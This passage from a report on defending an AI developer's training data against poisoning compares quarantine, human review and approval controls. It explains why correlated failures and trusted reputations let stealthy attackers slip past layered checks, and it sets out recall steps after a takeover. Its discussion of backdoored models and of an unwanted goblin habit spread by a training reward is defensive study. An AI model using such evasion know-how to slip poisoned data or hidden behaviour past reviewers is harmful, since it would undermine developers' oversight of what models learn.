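| Quarantine | Little help | Gives the owner time to raise the alarm | Little help |
| Human review, half recognised | 96% chance of finding at least one domain | 30% chance, or 84% after a warning from the record | 71% chance over the year, or a full reading at the cap |
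| Approval | May catch a visible change in answers | May catch a visible change in answers | Comparison with an older model may reveal gradual change |

Approval is the only control applied to the trained model, so it can catch an attack that the others miss, though it probably won't catch a backdoor.

### When multiplying miss rates gives the wrong answer

If quarantine misses 20% of takeovers and review misses 70%, the two together miss 14% (0.2 × 0.7) only if they fail independently, meaning that a takeover that gets past quarantine is no harder for reviewers to find than any other. A stealthy attacker might avoid alarming both the site's owner and the reviewers, in which case more than 14% would get through.

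Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption on software. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, this would have happened on about 127 cases if the failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made the same mistakes there.

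Poisoned documents from one attacker are likely to be similarly easy or hard to recognise. The 96% figure for the ten domains depends on reviewers having an independent 50% chance of recognising each poisoned document they read. If they instead recognised every document in half of all attacks and none in the other half, the average recognition rate would still be 50%, but their chance of catching the attacker would fall to about 50%, and reading more documents would hardly improve it.

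Adding more checks of the same kind can therefore achieve very little. Draganov and colleagues applied 11 defences to the training data, including filters, rewriting and methods that look for unusual patterns in a numerical summary of each example. None of them reliably stopped the attack. A developer who estimated the defences' combined miss rate by multiplying their individual miss rates on cruder attacks would have been far too confident in them.

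Using a second AI model to check the first has a similar weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies made them. Choosing the two best models as screeners may therefore give less protection than their separate scores suggest.

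People can also influence each other's checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses double-checked medicines more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most cases, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes how engineers who study human error allow for this, using five levels of dependence from zero to complete. If p is the chance that the second person misses something when working independently, the usual equation for high dependence raises that chance to (1 + p)/2 once the first person has missed it. If two reviewers each miss half of the poisoned documents they read, the share that both miss is 25% with no dependence, 37.5%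 with high dependence and 50% with complete dependence.

The company can't assume that any of these levels applies to its own staff, but it can measure the combined miss rate directly by sending its reviewers' test documents through the whole pipeline. The test set should include documents from both trusted and new accounts.

### How a good reputation weakens two controls

A bought or stolen reputation defeats scoring and may also make reviewers less careful. Suppose the company believes that scoring stops 60% of bad sources and that review finds 30% of attacks like the takeover. Scoring stops none of the sources whose reputation the attacker has bought, so at least 70% of these attacks get through. Multiplying the miss rates (0.4 × 0.7) would wrongly give 28%.

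If the company also saves time by reading only 200 documents from its high-scoring sources, the chance that review finds the takeover falls from 30% to 16%. If reviewers then become less careful because they know the source is trusted, and recognise only a quarter of the poisoned documents instead of half, the chance falls further, to 8%.

Some evidence suggests that people relax in this way. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, asked reviewers to judge the same research paper under different authors' names. Only 23% recommended rejection when they saw a prominent author's name, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw a little-known author's name. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, some nurses considered a second check superfluous when they knew the medicine and the patient.

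The effect may be smaller when the sign of status is less personal. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists to rate research summaries attributed to different countries and universities, and found only weak evidence that the attribution affected the ratings.

The company might as well hide the score from reviewers, since doing so takes little effort. Reviewers can still use facts from the record, such as when an account was opened and what else it posted, but they should give a first verdict on the text before seeing those facts. The company should also keep reading a fixed number of randomly chosen documents from high-scoring sources, however good their track record.

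### What happens after a discovery

Suppose the owner of the taken-over source reports that someone else has controlled it for seven weeks. The latest week's documents are still in quarantine, so the company can delete them before training. But the source supplied 2,550 documents over the previous six weeks, and the company has already trained six models on them. If the attacker poisoned 30 a week, 180 of those documents are poisoned.

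The company can now use its records to respond:

1. Stop the next training run and restore the last model trained before the takeover.
2. Find every document from the source since that date, including translations, summaries and rewritten versions.
3. Find every model trained on any of those documents, and every later model built from one of them.
4. Remove the source's documents, train a replacement and test it before release.
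5. Check other sources for the same account, claims or hosting details.

The company should remove all 2,550 documents, even if reviewers have identified only a few dozen as poisoned, because any poisoned documents they missed could still harm the model. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) altered 1% of the training data for image classifiers, then retrained the classifiers without the altered examples they assumed a developer had found. Even removing 80% of the altered examples did not eliminate the harm, because the classifiers learned it again from the rest.

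One method of correcting an existing model removed a backdoor when researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples, but it noticeably reduced the model's accuracy. It failed completely when they had swapped the labels of two classes instead of planting a backdoor. Retraining without any documents from the source is safer for the support model. The 2,550 documents are only about 2% of the material collected in those six weeks. Reviewers would need 85 hours to read them and could then restore the legitimate ones.

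Sometimes the company will be investigating a strange answer from the model rather than a report from the owner. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that traced poisoned training data from as little as one affected test example. The company could use a similar method to find suspicious documents, then look up their sources in the records. It should also keep the documents that reviewers have confirmed as clean. *SAGE* notes that investigations produce both clean and poisoned examples, but existing defences use only one kind. The company can compare uncertain documents with both.

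The search also has to include copied and derived datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) traced how questions meant for testing models had accidentally entered their training data. Two training datasets included material from the same set of mathematics questions, with leakage rates of 79.48% and 57.97%. Removing the questions from the original set would not have removed them from the copies. If the support company had shared its data with a partner, it would need to warn the partner too.

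An unwanted habit can spread before anyone finds the cause, even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and other creatures unusually often. Staff found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They traced the habit to a reward used to train that personality, and also found many goblin examples in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5.

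OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. When employees noticed the same habit in that model, the company added an instruction to its coding product to suppress it. A developer that finds poisoned data therefore has to check models still in training as well as those already released.

### The same hours at web scale

The support company's reviewers read 5% of its new documents in 33 hours. In the same time, they would read 0.0001% of a crawl of a billion web pages, and reading 5% of that crawl would take more than 800 working years.

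Using risk to choose which pages people review helps less than it did for the support model, because so many pages are risky. If the crawl included a million new domains, reading six pages from each would take about 100 working years.

Software has to do most of the screening, while people check how well it performs and investigate its most serious warnings. Caps for each domain do little against comments planted across many websites, but Graf and colleagues suggest that publishing platforms such as WordPress could make them harder to plant. That would protect many sites at once, including those that no developer's reviewers would ever read.

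Recall also takes longer for a large language model. If the records are complete, its developer can still find every page from a bad source quickly, but may then have to repeat a pretraining run that took months. The support company can train a clean replacement within a week.
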